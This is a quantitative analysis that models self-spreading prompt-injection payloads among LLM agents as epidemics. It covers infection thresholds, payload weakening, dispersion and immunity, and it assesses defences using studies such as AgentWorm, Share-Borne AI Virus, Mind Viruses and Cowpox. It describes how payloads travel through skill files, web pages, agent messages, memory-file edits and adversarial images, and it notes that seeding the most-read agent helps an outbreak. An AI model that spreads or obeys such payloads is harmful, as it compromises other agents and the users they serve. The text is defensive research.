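The shared-file model still gives every carrier, reader and copy of the payload the same chance of passing on an infection. In practice, copies can weaken as agents reword them, language models differ in how easily they are infected, and some agents have far more readers than others. The threshold formula must change to account for weakening copies and differences between models, while differences in readership mainly affect how often an outbreak dies out by chance.

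### Payloads that weaken along a chain

Let $\beta_h$ be the infection probability at the $h$-th hop, and let $d$ be the number of contacts a carrier has while infected ($c/\gamma$ in the SIS model). On average, a carrier then infects $R_h = d\beta_h$ agents at that hop, and one initial carrier leads to $R_1 R_2 \cdots R_h$ infections at hop $h$, as long as most agents are still susceptible.

Suppose $R_1 = 3$ and each rewording cuts $\beta$ by a fifth. Then $R_2$ to $R_6$ are 2.4, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.98, so new infections peak at about 26 at the fifth hop and then decline. The outbreak infects about 140 agents on average, however large the population is. An SIS model that used the first-hop value throughout would predict that 67% of agents stay infected.

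The best evidence on text that agents reword comes from comparing two AgentWorm experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 chains through each channel, up to five hops long. In two channels a web page or a skill file carried the payload, so the text stayed the same at every hop. In the third, each agent wrote the message itself. Here are the results next to those of the single-hop trials on Minimax-M2.5, which was also the default model for the chains:

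| Channel | Single trials: payload passed on | Chains: success per hop | Mean chain length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill file | 97% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Web page | 87% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Message written by the agent | 99% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

The first two channels did about as well in chains as in single trials, but the third did much worse in chains. If its first hop worked 99% of the time, its later hops must have averaged a little over 60% for the overall rate to be 74%. Zhang and colleagues saw the wording weaken along these chains, for instance from a coordinator's directive to a suggestion from a peer.

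The comparison is indirect, because they pooled all hops in a channel and did not define what counted as a successful hop. Their criterion was probably looser than their three-part test for infection, which web pages passed in only 66% of single trials. The chain lengths don't show whether $\beta$ kept falling. If the scripted first infection counts as a hop, a constant success rate of 74% per hop gives a mean length of 3.0, and 99% followed by 62% gives 3.2, a difference too small to detect with thirty chains.

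In other studies, transmission also weakened with distance but did not vanish. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, planted a bias in one of six agents and found that it weakened as it spread through the network but persisted. In the coding teams of *Mind Viruses*, ideas spread less when the team's layout required more hops. In the study's longer chains, where carriers could copy the payload from a file, the infection rate dipped once and then held steady.

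### Omission and rewording have different effects

In the main experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attacker's service restored the payload in every new file. The researchers also tested a version without that service, only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 of the small groups and two runs each. This version spread much less. The planted file fully infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, and the payload reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%.

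Most of the loss came from assistants that had the payload in memory and wrote a document without it:

| Hop of the writer | Documents that omitted the payload | Documents that carried it | Spreading instruction verbatim | Goal verbatim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32% | 50 | 72% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 14 | 79% | 64% |
| 3 | 64% | 5 | 80% | 60% |

The last two columns cover only documents that carried the payload. Most of these copies of the payload were intact, and the spreading instruction survived word for word as often at the third hop as at the first.

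An omission lowers $\beta$ because it removes one opportunity to infect a reader, but $\beta$ does not fall further at the next hop because the other copies are as strong as before. The effects of rewording can build up because every later copy carries the changes.

In these data, the share of documents with the payload fell from 68% to 35% after the first hop and then levelled off. If readers remain equally easy to infect, $\beta$ also falls by about half after the first hop and then stays constant. A forecast should use the later value, since nearly all infections in a large outbreak happen beyond the first hop. In the earlier shared-file example, halving the share of infected files cut the endemic level from 55% to 11%.

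The levelling-off is uncertain. The percentages imply that third-hop carriers wrote only about 14 documents, so the 95% interval around their 64% runs from roughly 35% to 87%. The doubling between the first two hops is better supported because it is based on about 74 and 40 documents, although documents from the same run aren't independent.

### The next-generation matrix

When agents differ, a single $\beta$ is no longer enough. Wu and colleagues propose the standard tool from epidemiology, the next-generation matrix. Each entry gives the number of agents of one type that a carrier of another type infects before it recovers, when everyone is susceptible. For carriers of type $a$ and recipients of type $b$,

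$$K_{ba} = \frac{\lambda_{a\to b}}{\gamma_a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[q_{a\to b}\right]$$

where $\lambda_{a\to b}$ is the rate at which a type-$a$ carrier sends material to type-$b$ agents, $\gamma_a$ is its recovery rate and $q_{a\to b}$ is the chance that the recipient adopts it. The expectation averages over how much of the unsafe material the recipient receives. With one type of agent, the matrix shrinks to a single number, $d$ contacts times $q$, which is the usual $R_0$.

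Multiplying the matrix by a list of the current numbers of carriers of each type gives the expected numbers in the next generation. After several generations, the proportions of the types settle, and the total then changes by the same factor each generation. That factor is the spectral radius of the matrix (its largest eigenvalue), and it takes the place of $R_0$.

Suppose two groups of equal size have the AgentWorm infection probabilities of Minimax-M2.5 (0.84) and Kimi-K2.5 (0.40), and each carrier has 1.5 contacts on average before it recovers. With even mixing, half of a carrier's contacts are in each group, so it infects $0.75 \times 0.84 = 0.63$ Minimax agents and $0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.30$ Kimi agents. A carrier from either group therefore infects 0.93 agents in total, so $R_0 = 0.93$ and the outbreak dies out.

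Now let 90% of contacts stay within the carrier's own group. With columns for the infecting group and rows for the infected one, Minimax first in both,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1.134 & 0.126 \\ 0.060 & 0.540 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is $1.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.84$, and the others follow the same pattern. The larger eigenvalue is

$$R_0 = \frac{1.674 + \sqrt{1.674^2 - 4 \times 0.6048}}{2} = 1.15$$

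where 1.674 is the sum of the diagonal entries and 0.6048 is the determinant. The outbreak can now persist, although no agent has become easier to infect and no carrier has more contacts. Minimax agents mostly meet other Minimax agents, and among themselves they are above the threshold. The crossing point is at about 70% of contacts within the group.

This may not be visible in the early numbers. Starting from one carrier in each group, the expected totals over the next four generations are 1.86, 1.90, 2.06 and 2.30. The outbreak first shrinks because the Kimi carrier infects few agents, and only later does its growth approach 15% per generation. By then, about 91% of the carriers are Minimax agents.

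The formula $1 - 1/R_0$ for the share of agents infected at equilibrium doesn't hold for mixed populations. For $R_0 = 1.15$ it gives 13%, but solving the SIS equations for both groups gives 13% of Minimax agents and under 2% of Kimi agents, or about 7% overall.

Below the threshold, the matrix also gives the expected size of an outbreak. Wu and colleagues add up the infections over all generations as $(I-K)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If 60% of contacts stay within the group, $R_0$ is 0.96. An outbreak then averages 25 infections, including the first carrier, if it starts with a Minimax agent, and 21 if it starts with a Kimi agent.

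Mixing matters here because, at 1.5 contacts, the population is close to the threshold. Under the AgentWorm projection's assumptions of five contacts per cycle and 5% recovery, both groups are far above the threshold however they mix. Wu and colleagues did not measure the matrix, and we can't estimate it from their harm rates, which don't show whether an affected agent passes anything on.

The same matrix can handle a changing payload if each version counts as a type. Suppose a carrier of the original infects 1.5 agents, of which 75% get a verbatim copy and the rest a reworded one, and a carrier of the reworded version infects only 0.5 agents. A reworded copy never turns back into the original, so one off-diagonal entry is zero and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, $1.5 \times 0.75 = 1.125$ and 0.5. The outbreak can persist because each carrier of the original passes it verbatim to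 more than one agent. If only 60% of copies were verbatim, the larger eigenvalue would be 0.9 and the outbreak would die out, even though carriers of the original would still infect 1.5 agents each.

### A few carriers cause most infections

An average such as $R_0 = 1.5$ can arise when each carrier infects one or two agents, or when most infect none and a few infect ten. The 12 runs with 30 assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were closer to the second case. Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected no one, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions.

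Chance alone would produce some of this inequality. If all carriers were equally infectious and each infected 0.9 others on average, as in these runs, the number of infections per carrier would follow a Poisson distribution. About 41% of carriers would infect no one, and the top 20% would cause about 53% of transmissions. The 69% is moderately higher, so chance doesn't explain all of the inequality.

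Late infections only partly explain why transmission was uneven. Among assistants infected by step 30, with about 20 or more steps left in the run, 43% infected no one and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

Epidemiologists summarise the inequality with a dispersion parameter, usually written $k$ but here $\kappa$ because $k$ already stands for contacts. They fit a negative binomial distribution to the number of infections per carrier, with mean $R$ and variance $R + R^2/\kappa$. The distribution is close to Poisson when $\kappa$ is large, and a few carriers do most of the spreading when it is small. The estimates were 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B and more than 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna, with 0.79 for all runs together. The paper gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19.

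These values are rough because each model had only three runs and the researchers had to infer who infected whom. Kimi's low value is probably due largely to the one assistant that infected 19 others. For Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions, which is about what chance would produce.

How many assistants a carrier infects seems to depend on how many agents read its files. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 assistants, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. Widely read assistants weren't easier to infect. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the widely read ones and 92% of the others caught the goal. But in most runs the widely read ones caught it earlier, because the schedule gave them earlier turns, so they had more time to spread it.

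### Unequal spreading and chance extinction

Dispersion doesn't change $R_0$ or the threshold, but it strongly affects how often an outbreak fails to take hold. As in the pairwise model, the probability $q$ that the chain from one carrier dies out is the smallest solution of an equation, whose form now depends on the dispersion:

$$q = e^{-R_0(1-q)} \quad\text{(Poisson)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad q = \left(1 + \frac{R_0(1-q)}{\kappa}\right)^{-\kappa} \quad\text{(dispersion } \kappa\text{)}$$

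For $R_0 = 1.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, squaring the second equation gives $q^2(4 - 3q) = 1$. One solution is $q = 1$, and dividing it out leaves $3q^2 - q - 1 = 0$, so $q = (1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or 77%. The Poisson equation gives 42%. If $n$ carriers start separate chains, the probability that all of them die out is $q^n$:

| Dispersion, with $R_0 = 1.5$ | One initial carrier | Three | Ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
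| Poisson (all carriers alike) | 42% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.79 (all runs together) | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.37 (Kimi-K2.6) | 81% | 53% | 12% |

The second row gives the familiar rule $1/R_0$. With a constant recovery rate, some carriers stay infectious much longer than others, so the number of infections per carrier follows a geometric distribution, which is the case $\kappa = 1$. *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* (2026) uses the same distribution for the infections a carrier causes in each part of a divided population.

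In simulations, outbreaks often fail to occur even above the threshold. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ran 21,000 random simulations, without language models, of a false claim spreading among 32 agents, some of which correct it. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents asserted the claim. When each sender split a fixed amount of communication among its contacts and the reproduction number was 1.2, 16–28% of runs became outbreaks, depending on how many links each agent had. For one carrier, the geometric rule gives an outbreak probability of $1 - 1/1.2$, or 17%.

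The 30-assistant runs fit less well. Each began with three planted files, and all 12 produced an outbreak even though four of the 36 assistants given those files never took up the goal. With the pooled early $R$ of 1.66 and $\kappa = 0.79$, three chains would all die out 26% of the time, so the probability of outbreaks in all 12 runs would be about 2.5%. However, $R_0$ was probably higher than 1.66, and the researchers had built the workflow to prevent early extinction.

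The three planted files still spread unequally, with two of them mostly serving as backups. In 10 of the 12 runs, a single file and its descendants accounted for more than half of all infections, and the median share across the runs was 73%.

All these extinction probabilities assume that the first carrier is a random agent. An attacker who knows which agent's files everyone reads can start there, and the chain will then die out much less often than the table shows.

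### Agents that share one model

Carriers can differ in how many agents they infect. Susceptibility can also vary, and it may rise or fall for all agents at once when they run on the same model.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be immune to a payload or vulnerable to it, a vulnerable model is infected with probability 0.8 per contact, and a carrier has three contacts before it recovers. If all agents in a population run on one model, $R_0$ is either 2.4 or 0. Half of such populations are safe, and in the other half an outbreak that takes hold settles with 58% of agents infected. If instead half of each population runs on a vulnerable model and half on an immune one, with even mixing, $R_0$ is always 1.2 and the endemic level is 8% of all agents. A modeller who treats all agents as identical, with the average $\beta$ of 0.4, would get the mixed population's $R_0$ right but predict an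 endemic level of 17% instead of 8%.

The average infection probability is the same in both arrangements, but the one-model populations have a higher average endemic level (29% against 8%), and their outcomes are much less predictable. Thousands of trials with one payload can't show how well the next one will spread in such a population.

Niu and colleagues ran a small experiment that may show this kind of correlation. Six copies of grok-4.3, connected in a ring or with more links, worked on 36 invented yes-or-no tasks while one of them asserted a false answer. In every layout, a third of the agents directly exposed to the claim adopted it. The researchers followed the claim to the end on 12 of the tasks. If each carrier exposes each neighbour once, and each exposure has an independent one-in-three chance of success, about 20% of the other agents should eventually adopt the claim in the ring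 and about 69% in the fully connected layout. The measured shares were 20% in the ring and 33% in the fully connected layout.

The independent model works for the ring, where agents rarely hear the claim twice, but badly overestimates adoption in the fully connected group, where they would often hear it repeatedly. This may be because copies of one AI model that reject a claim once keep rejecting it. But agents in the full group also hear from more peers who reject the claim, which could lower adoption too. The result is based on only 12 tasks.

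Wu and colleagues also note that common model versions and shared prompts can cluster failures, so several agents may go wrong at about the same time. This matters for how outbreaks begin. The extinction table shows that with ten initial carriers, at least one almost always starts an outbreak.

Agents with the same model name aren't always identical. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that one payload behaved inconsistently on DeepSeek-V4-Pro depending on which company served the model. The search continued until it produced a payload that spread through several providers. A population served by several providers may therefore be a little more varied than its list of models suggests.

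### When network structure predicts nothing

In theory, the pattern of links can matter a great deal, but Niu and colleagues show that this depends on how communication scales with the number of links. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, the reproduction number is proportional to the spectral radius of the network's table of links. In a star of 32 agents, with one hub linked to all the others, agents average fewer than two links each, but the spectral radius is $\sqrt{31} \approx 5.6$. An outbreak therefore starts about as easily as in a network where every agent has five or six links. If each sender instead divides a fixed budget among its contacts, extra links make each link weaker, and the reproduction number is the same for every layout.

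Their grok-4.3 experiment behaved like the first case. When the number of links per agent rose from two to four to five, the first carrier convinced an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others.

The 36 small groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed no such pattern. The researchers compared the final share of infected assistants with nine measures, including group size, number of sharing partners, readers per file and how tightly the contacts clustered. Pooled over the four models, every rank correlation was between −0.05 and +0.07. Individual models differed in direction, with GPT-OSS-120B spreading the payload further in larger and better-connected groups (correlations of 0.37 to 0.46) and Luna spreading it less where agents had more partners (−0.41). The researchers don't interpret these trends because they made so many comparisons.

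Nonetheless, for Luna and Kimi, the infected share ranged from 0% to 100% among groups with the same level of activity. The researchers attribute this to the workflow, meaning which files the planted file reaches and how widely people share them. Chance extinction must also contribute, since the planted file infected nobody in about a fifth of the runs with these two models. The language model can't explain the variation, because it was the same in every group being compared.

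The null result holds for these groups, but their networks had little structure to detect. Every network was a connected random graph without strong hubs, about half of all possible links were present, and the planted file could eventually reach everyone. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the payload infected nearly all assistants, so there was almost no variation for any measure to explain. A better test would keep the model, payload and total number of file reads fixed, and compare a network where reads are spread evenly with one where everyone depends on the same two or three people's files.

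## Adding immunity or a cure to the model

A defence can change the SIS equation in four ways. A filter on incoming messages or a warning in the agents' instructions lowers the infection probability $\beta$. Regular resets raise the recovery rate $\gamma$. Letting agents read fewer messages and files lowers the number of contacts $c$. A measure that permanently prevents some agents from being infected removes them from the susceptible group.

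Because $R_0 = c\beta/\gamma$, halving $\beta$, halving $c$ and doubling $\gamma$ all have the same effect on the threshold and the endemic level, but they differ in speed. With $\gamma$ doubled, an outbreak still above the threshold grows twice as fast as it would with $\beta$ halved, and one below the threshold dies out twice as fast.

### The critical immune share

Suppose that a share $v$ of agents can't catch the payload. With even mixing, the first carrier has a share $v$ of its contacts with immune agents, so it infects $R_0(1-v)$ agents instead of $R_0$. That is less than 1 when

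$$v > 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

This critical immune share is 50% for $R_0 = 2$, 75% for $R_0 = 4$ and 90% for $R_0 = 10$. The endemic level has the same formula, because in both cases growth stops once that share of contacts causes no new infections, whether the contacted agents are immune or already have the payload.

Immunity below the critical share still helps. Only $1 - v - i$ of the agents are susceptible, so the SIS equation becomes

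$$\frac{di}{dt} = c\beta\, i\,(1-v-i) - \gamma\, i$$

and the outbreak settles at $1 - v - 1/R_0$.

Now suppose instead that every agent gets partial protection, which blocks each transmission with probability $e$. The reproduction number becomes $R_0(1-e)$, so the threshold is at the same value as before. The endemic level is different, at $1 - 1/[R_0(1-e)]$. For $R_0 = 4$:

| Protection ($v$ or $e$) | Full immunity for a share $v$ | Partial protection $e$ for all |
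| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 5% | 17% |
| 75% | dies out | dies out |

Partial protection does worse than immunity because an agent that resists the payload once may still be infected by a later exposure. If a defence halves the success rate, it may have made half of the agents immune or made every agent half as easy to infect. Only exposing the same agents repeatedly can distinguish the two cases.

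### Judging measured defences by the threshold

With five contacts per cycle, the AgentWorm projection stays above the threshold if a contact succeeds with probability above about 0.01 at 5% recovery, or 0.20 at 50% recovery. These limits are useful for judging the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested.

They took three levels of written rules from advice that OpenClaw users actually share. The mildest told agents to be careful with external actions and links. The next added that content from web pages, emails and other users is data and not instructions. The strictest also banned changes to the agent's own files at the request of outsiders. Each level faced all nine combinations of channel and command, with 180 trials in total over four language models. The table puts the measured rates through the paper's own SIS formulas:

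| Defence | Success rate per contact | Endemic level at 5% recovery | Endemic level at 50% recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65% | 96% | 52% |
| General caution | 55% | 96% | 48% |
| Outside content is data | 53% | 96% | 46% |
| No changes to own files | 37% | 95% | 34% |
| Commands blocked | 70% (payload passed on) | 97% | 54% |
| Sandbox | 0% | dies out | dies out |

The strictest rules cut the success rate by 43%, but stopping the outbreak would take a cut of 98% if 5% of carriers recover each cycle, or 69% if 50% do. With the strictest rules in place, operators would still have to clean about 65% of carriers every cycle to stop it, compared with 76% without them. Alternatively, they could limit contacts, but at 5% recovery each carrier could have only one contact every seven cycles.

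The rules also performed unevenly across channels. Under the strictest level, attacks succeeded in 25% of trials through web pages, 35% through messages and 50% through skills. All three are above 0.20, so choosing a different channel wouldn't change the verdict. (Moving from the first to the second level seemed to make the skill channel worse, from 65% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues explain why this might happen, but with 60 trials behind each figure the difference could easily be chance.)

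The row for blocked commands counts carriers without symptoms, so it uses the rate at which agents passed the payload on. Without any defence, that rate is 76%, which gives 56% at 50% recovery, so blocking commands barely changes the outbreak.

The sandbox is the only measure in the table that meets the threshold for preventing an outbreak, but the trials alone don't prove that it does. Zero successes in 180 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%, and at 5% recovery the rate must stay below 1.05%. Ruling out an outbreak on statistics alone would take about 285 trials without a success. The better argument is that the sandbox discards the agent's edits regardless of the language model's output.

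If sandboxed agents count as immune and there are no other defences, about 98% of agents would need a sandbox to reach the critical immune share at 5% recovery, and 69% at 50% recovery. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. Only 36 of these were backups of set-ups that people had run. If those 36 are typical, at most about 10% of agents are sandboxed.

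### Why a short warning worked elsewhere

*Mind Viruses* reports a much better result for written instructions. The researchers added one paragraph to the default SOUL.md, warning about patterns of thought that spread themselves. Infections fell to almost nothing, and the defence still worked when they searched for new payloads designed to get past it. Without the warning, the first carrier in a chain infected 61% of its partners, close to AgentWorm's starting rate of 65%.

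I think the wording explains some of the gap. Under the AgentWorm rules, an agent should distrust requests from untrusted sources, but the payloads arrive as setup steps from a colleague or a recommended skill, so the agent first has to decide that the colleague is untrusted. The *Mind Viruses* warning describes the spreading itself, which every self-spreading payload has to request.

The experiments differ in other ways too:

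- *Mind Viruses* mostly used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the AgentWorm defence tests used four other models. The language model matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the *Mind Viruses* payloads without any warning at all.
- AgentWorm's carriers could try three times, with up to eight turns per attempt. A *Mind Viruses* carrier had one session of ten turns.
- *Mind Viruses* used only messages between agents. This can't be the main reason, since AgentWorm's strictest rules still let 35% of attacks through by message.

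Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the agent finds the rule and the payload in the same file, treats both as equally trustworthy and follows the one with more concrete steps. This can only matter once the payload is in the file, so it doesn't explain why an agent with a rule against editing that file edited it. Testing the *Mind Viruses* paragraph against the AgentWorm payloads on the same four models would settle much of this.

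A model also needs a number for "almost nothing." If 1% of contacts with warned agents still succeeded, the AgentWorm projection at 5% recovery would be right at its threshold.

In many of the failed transmissions, the warned agent went further and persuaded the carrier to remove the payload. One cured agent then wrote a note in its SOUL.md about the compromise and told itself to prefer scepticism to efficiency. This gives warned agents a second role in the equation. If a share $v$ of agents carry the warning and each contact with one of them cures a carrier with probability $h$, a rare payload grows at the rate

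$$c\beta(1-v) - \gamma - c\,h\,v$$

With one contact per round, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, $R_0$ is 10, so immunity alone would have to cover 90% of agents to stop the spread. If carriers are also cured at a rate of $h = 0.2$, the growth rate is already negative with 65% of agents immune. This value of $h$ is a guess, because the study doesn't report how often carriers were cured.

### Cowpox, a cure that spreads

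If cured agents can cure others, the defence also spreads as an epidemic. In *Cowpox*, Wu and colleagues built such a cure for the image-sharing agents of *Agent Smith*. The defender controls a few agents, which use a language model to check their own answers. When an answer looks harmful, the agent replaces the adversarial image in its album with a cure, a harmless image that ranks slightly above the adversarial one when an agent looks for something to send. Agents then pass on the cure instead of the adversarial image.

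The checker doesn't have to be very good, because an agent usually receives the payload several times, which gives the checker several chances to catch it. When judging a single turn, the checker missed 12.5% of harmful outputs.

Let $i$ be the share of agents with the payload, $w$ the share with the cure, and $s = 1 - i - w$ the rest. Four probabilities describe what a questioner does to an answerer:

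- $\beta$: a carrier infects a susceptible agent.
- $\delta$: a cured agent passes the cure to a susceptible agent.
- $\epsilon$: a cured agent cures a carrier.
- $\eta$: a carrier reinfects a cured agent.

Each agent answers in half of all rounds, as before, so

$$i_{t+1} = i_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta\, i_t s_t - (\epsilon - \eta)\, i_t w_t\right]$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\delta\, w_t s_t + (\epsilon - \eta)\, i_t w_t\right]$$

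Wu and colleagues show that $\epsilon > \eta$ is enough for the payload to disappear. The second equation makes this easy to see. If $\epsilon > \eta$, neither term in the bracket is negative, so the cured share rises until it reaches 100%. They assume $\delta = \epsilon$ to simplify the proof, but the argument works for any positive $\delta$. If $\epsilon < \eta$, the payload takes over everyone instead. (Their proposition also says $\epsilon \ge \eta$ in one place. Equality isn't enough, because the infected share then never falls.)

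The condition doesn't depend on $\beta$, so a cure that beats the payload when the two meet eventually eliminates it, however contagious the payload is among healthy agents. But $\beta$ still affects how many agents catch the payload before then.

How much damage happens before that depends on how far the infection has spread when the first cure appears. A Cowpox agent has to receive the payload before it can make a cure. With 4 Cowpox agents among 128, about one transmission in 32 reaches one of them, so roughly 32 transmissions happen before the first cure, and by then about a quarter of the agents are carriers. If the recurrence starts there, with illustrative values $\beta = \delta = \epsilon = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the infected share peaks at 82% after nine more rounds and falls below 5% after 23.

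The simulation results broadly match my example. With 128 agents, 4 of them running Cowpox, the share behaving harmfully peaked at 55–78% across four versions of the adversarial image and was at most 3% by round 50. Without Cowpox, it was 94–99% by round 50. The peaks are lower than in my example, perhaps because all four Cowpox agents keep adding cures, which the equations leave out.

Cowpox ends an outbreak, but most agents still caught the payload at some point. By round 32, 84–92% had caught it, compared with 94–100% without the defence.

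More Cowpox agents shorten the head start, and with 16 of them the peak fell to nearly 40%. A larger population with the same 4 Cowpox agents had a later and higher peak. The head-start calculation suggests that this is because about 128 transmissions happen among 512 agents before the first cure. The cure then has to reach four times as many carriers as in the smaller population. A defender should therefore add Cowpox agents in proportion to the population.

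The researchers also released a second payload at round 65, built from the cure and designed to outrank it. It spread much less than the first. They argue that every payload has a cure, because a cure only has to rank highly, while a payload must also cause harm. That seems right for this retrieval system, but the argument doesn't address how long a defender takes to find the cure, and each new payload can spread in the meantime.

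#### What happens when agents lose the cure

The equations assume that an agent keeps either image unless another agent replaces it. In the simulations, both images eventually drop out of an agent's album, and they do so sooner when the album is small.

If every agent with the payload or the cure loses it with probability $\gamma$ per round, the cure has its own epidemic threshold. Even after the payload has gone, the cure persists only if $\delta > 2\gamma$, and the fraction of agents that have the cure settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\delta$.

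When agents can forget, the condition $\epsilon > \eta$ no longer guarantees that the cure eliminates the payload. Suppose $\beta = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.3$, and the cure spreads poorly among healthy agents, with $\delta = 0.3$. The payload then settles at about 17% of agents, far below the 75% it reaches without a cure, and the cure settles at 39%. With no forgetting, the cure would eliminate the payload at the same transmission probabilities.

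A low $\delta$ is plausible because, according to Wu and colleagues, an agent needs traces of the harmful conversation in its chat history to retrieve the cure. Longer histories lowered the peak in their simulations, which is consistent with this. But they didn't measure $\delta$, $\epsilon$ or $\eta$, so the simulations support the general explanation without testing the equations.

### The objection that the cure takes over

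Ma and colleagues object that a successful cure replaces one takeover with another. Their model has the same three groups, which they call benign, infected and cured, and the share of agents that moves from group $x$ to group $y$ in a round is

$$\Phi_{x,y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,T(y\mid x)\,p_x\,p_y$$

where $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the sizes of the groups and $T(y\mid x)$ is the chance that a meeting converts the agent. They give the condition for a successful cure as $T(\text{cured}\mid\text{infected}) > T(\text{infected}\mid\text{benign})$, or $\epsilon > \beta$ in Cowpox notation, and attribute it to Cowpox. The Cowpox condition is $\epsilon > \eta$, which is much easier to meet against a payload with $\beta$ close to 1. (A few paragraphs later they require both.)

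Their argument rests on retrieval entropy, $E = -\sum P\log P$, where $P$ is the share of retrievals that go to each image. Entropy is high when agents pick many different images and zero when they all pick the same one. For a mixed population,

$$E \le p_b E_b + p_r E_r + p_o E_o + E_{\text{mix}}$$

with $b$, $r$ and $o$ for benign, infected and cured agents. $E_{\text{mix}}$ depends only on the sizes of the groups and vanishes when one group contains everyone. Cured agents nearly always pick the cure, so $E_o$ is close to zero. As the cured share approaches 100%, the whole right-hand side approaches zero as well.

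The algebra is correct, but immunity in the three-group model has a drawback because it is the same thing as displacement. Keeping out a payload with $R_0 = 10$ requires 90% of agents to be immune, which here means they send the same image over and over.

But the collapse depends on the cure reaching every agent and, again, on agents not forgetting it. In my example with forgetting, only 39% of agents hold the cure, so the bound is well above zero.

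To test the objection, Ma and colleagues reran Cowpox and added up retrieval entropy over 64 rounds. With LLaVA-1.5, the total was 41–60% of the total for a population that wasn't attacked, compared with 27–29% for one attacked without any defence. If normal entropy stays roughly steady, these totals imply that agents under Cowpox had 30–63% of normal variety in the second half of the run. This is a substantial loss but not a collapse, and variety was recovering by the end in two of the settings.

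The conversations also drifted further from normal in meaning under Cowpox (0.16–0.40 on a cosine scale, compared with 0.10–0.12 for the paper's own method). The agents' conversations varied in meaning from one another about as much under both methods.

Results with other language models look worse for Cowpox but are harder to interpret. With Qwen2-VL, the entropy total was 34% of normal under Cowpox and 33% with no defence. However, 67% of agents were still visibly infected at round 24, so the payload may have caused much of the loss. (Some of the data also need checking. The infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to two decimals, with and without Cowpox, and so are the diversity figures for two of the border attacks.)

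Cowpox partly addresses this problem. When Wu and colleagues made the cure from the adversarial image, agents described it much as they described the original harmless picture, so that picture's content isn't lost. GPT-4o's ratings of the agents' answers also recovered after the outbreak, and Cowpox barely changed the ratings in a healthy population. Neither test measures variety, though, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Cowpox agents tend to pick only one or two cures, which could make conversations monotonous. They suggest making Cowpox agents send out cures based on different images.

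It would be better if agents retrieved the cure only when their recent history contained harmful content. They could then keep it in their albums without using it, and immunity would no longer reduce variety. The description of Cowpox suggests a cure like this, but variety still fell late in most of the reruns, so agents don't seem to have stopped using the cure within 64 rounds.

Ma and colleagues' own defence gives the model a very high recovery rate rather than adding a cured group. Before each chat, an agent simulates several conversations with itself in different roles. If the different roles keep retrieving the same image and giving similar answers, the agent searches its album for the adversarial image and deletes it. In a test with 800 agents, one check caught 88–100% of infected agents. If a check catches 90% and repeated checks are independent, an infected agent stays infected for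 0.11 further rounds on average and infects about 0.06 other agents, even at $\beta = 1$.

No more than 5.5% of agents were ever infected in any run, and in most runs none were, because the agents deleted the payload before the first chat. Those infection-free runs show that the method stops introductions, but not that it can end an established outbreak. Each check also wrongly flagged about 6–7% of healthy agents, and in a separate test the clean-up deleted about a fifth of the harmless images along with 98% of the adversarial ones.

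The two defences also need very different levels of adoption. An agent that cleans itself before every chat is practically immune but doesn't directly protect others, so enough agents must do this to reach the critical immune share. For a perfect image in a ten-image album, $R_0$ is about 10, so roughly 90% of agents would have to clean themselves. Cowpox worked with 3% adoption because its cure spreads to agents that the defender doesn't control.
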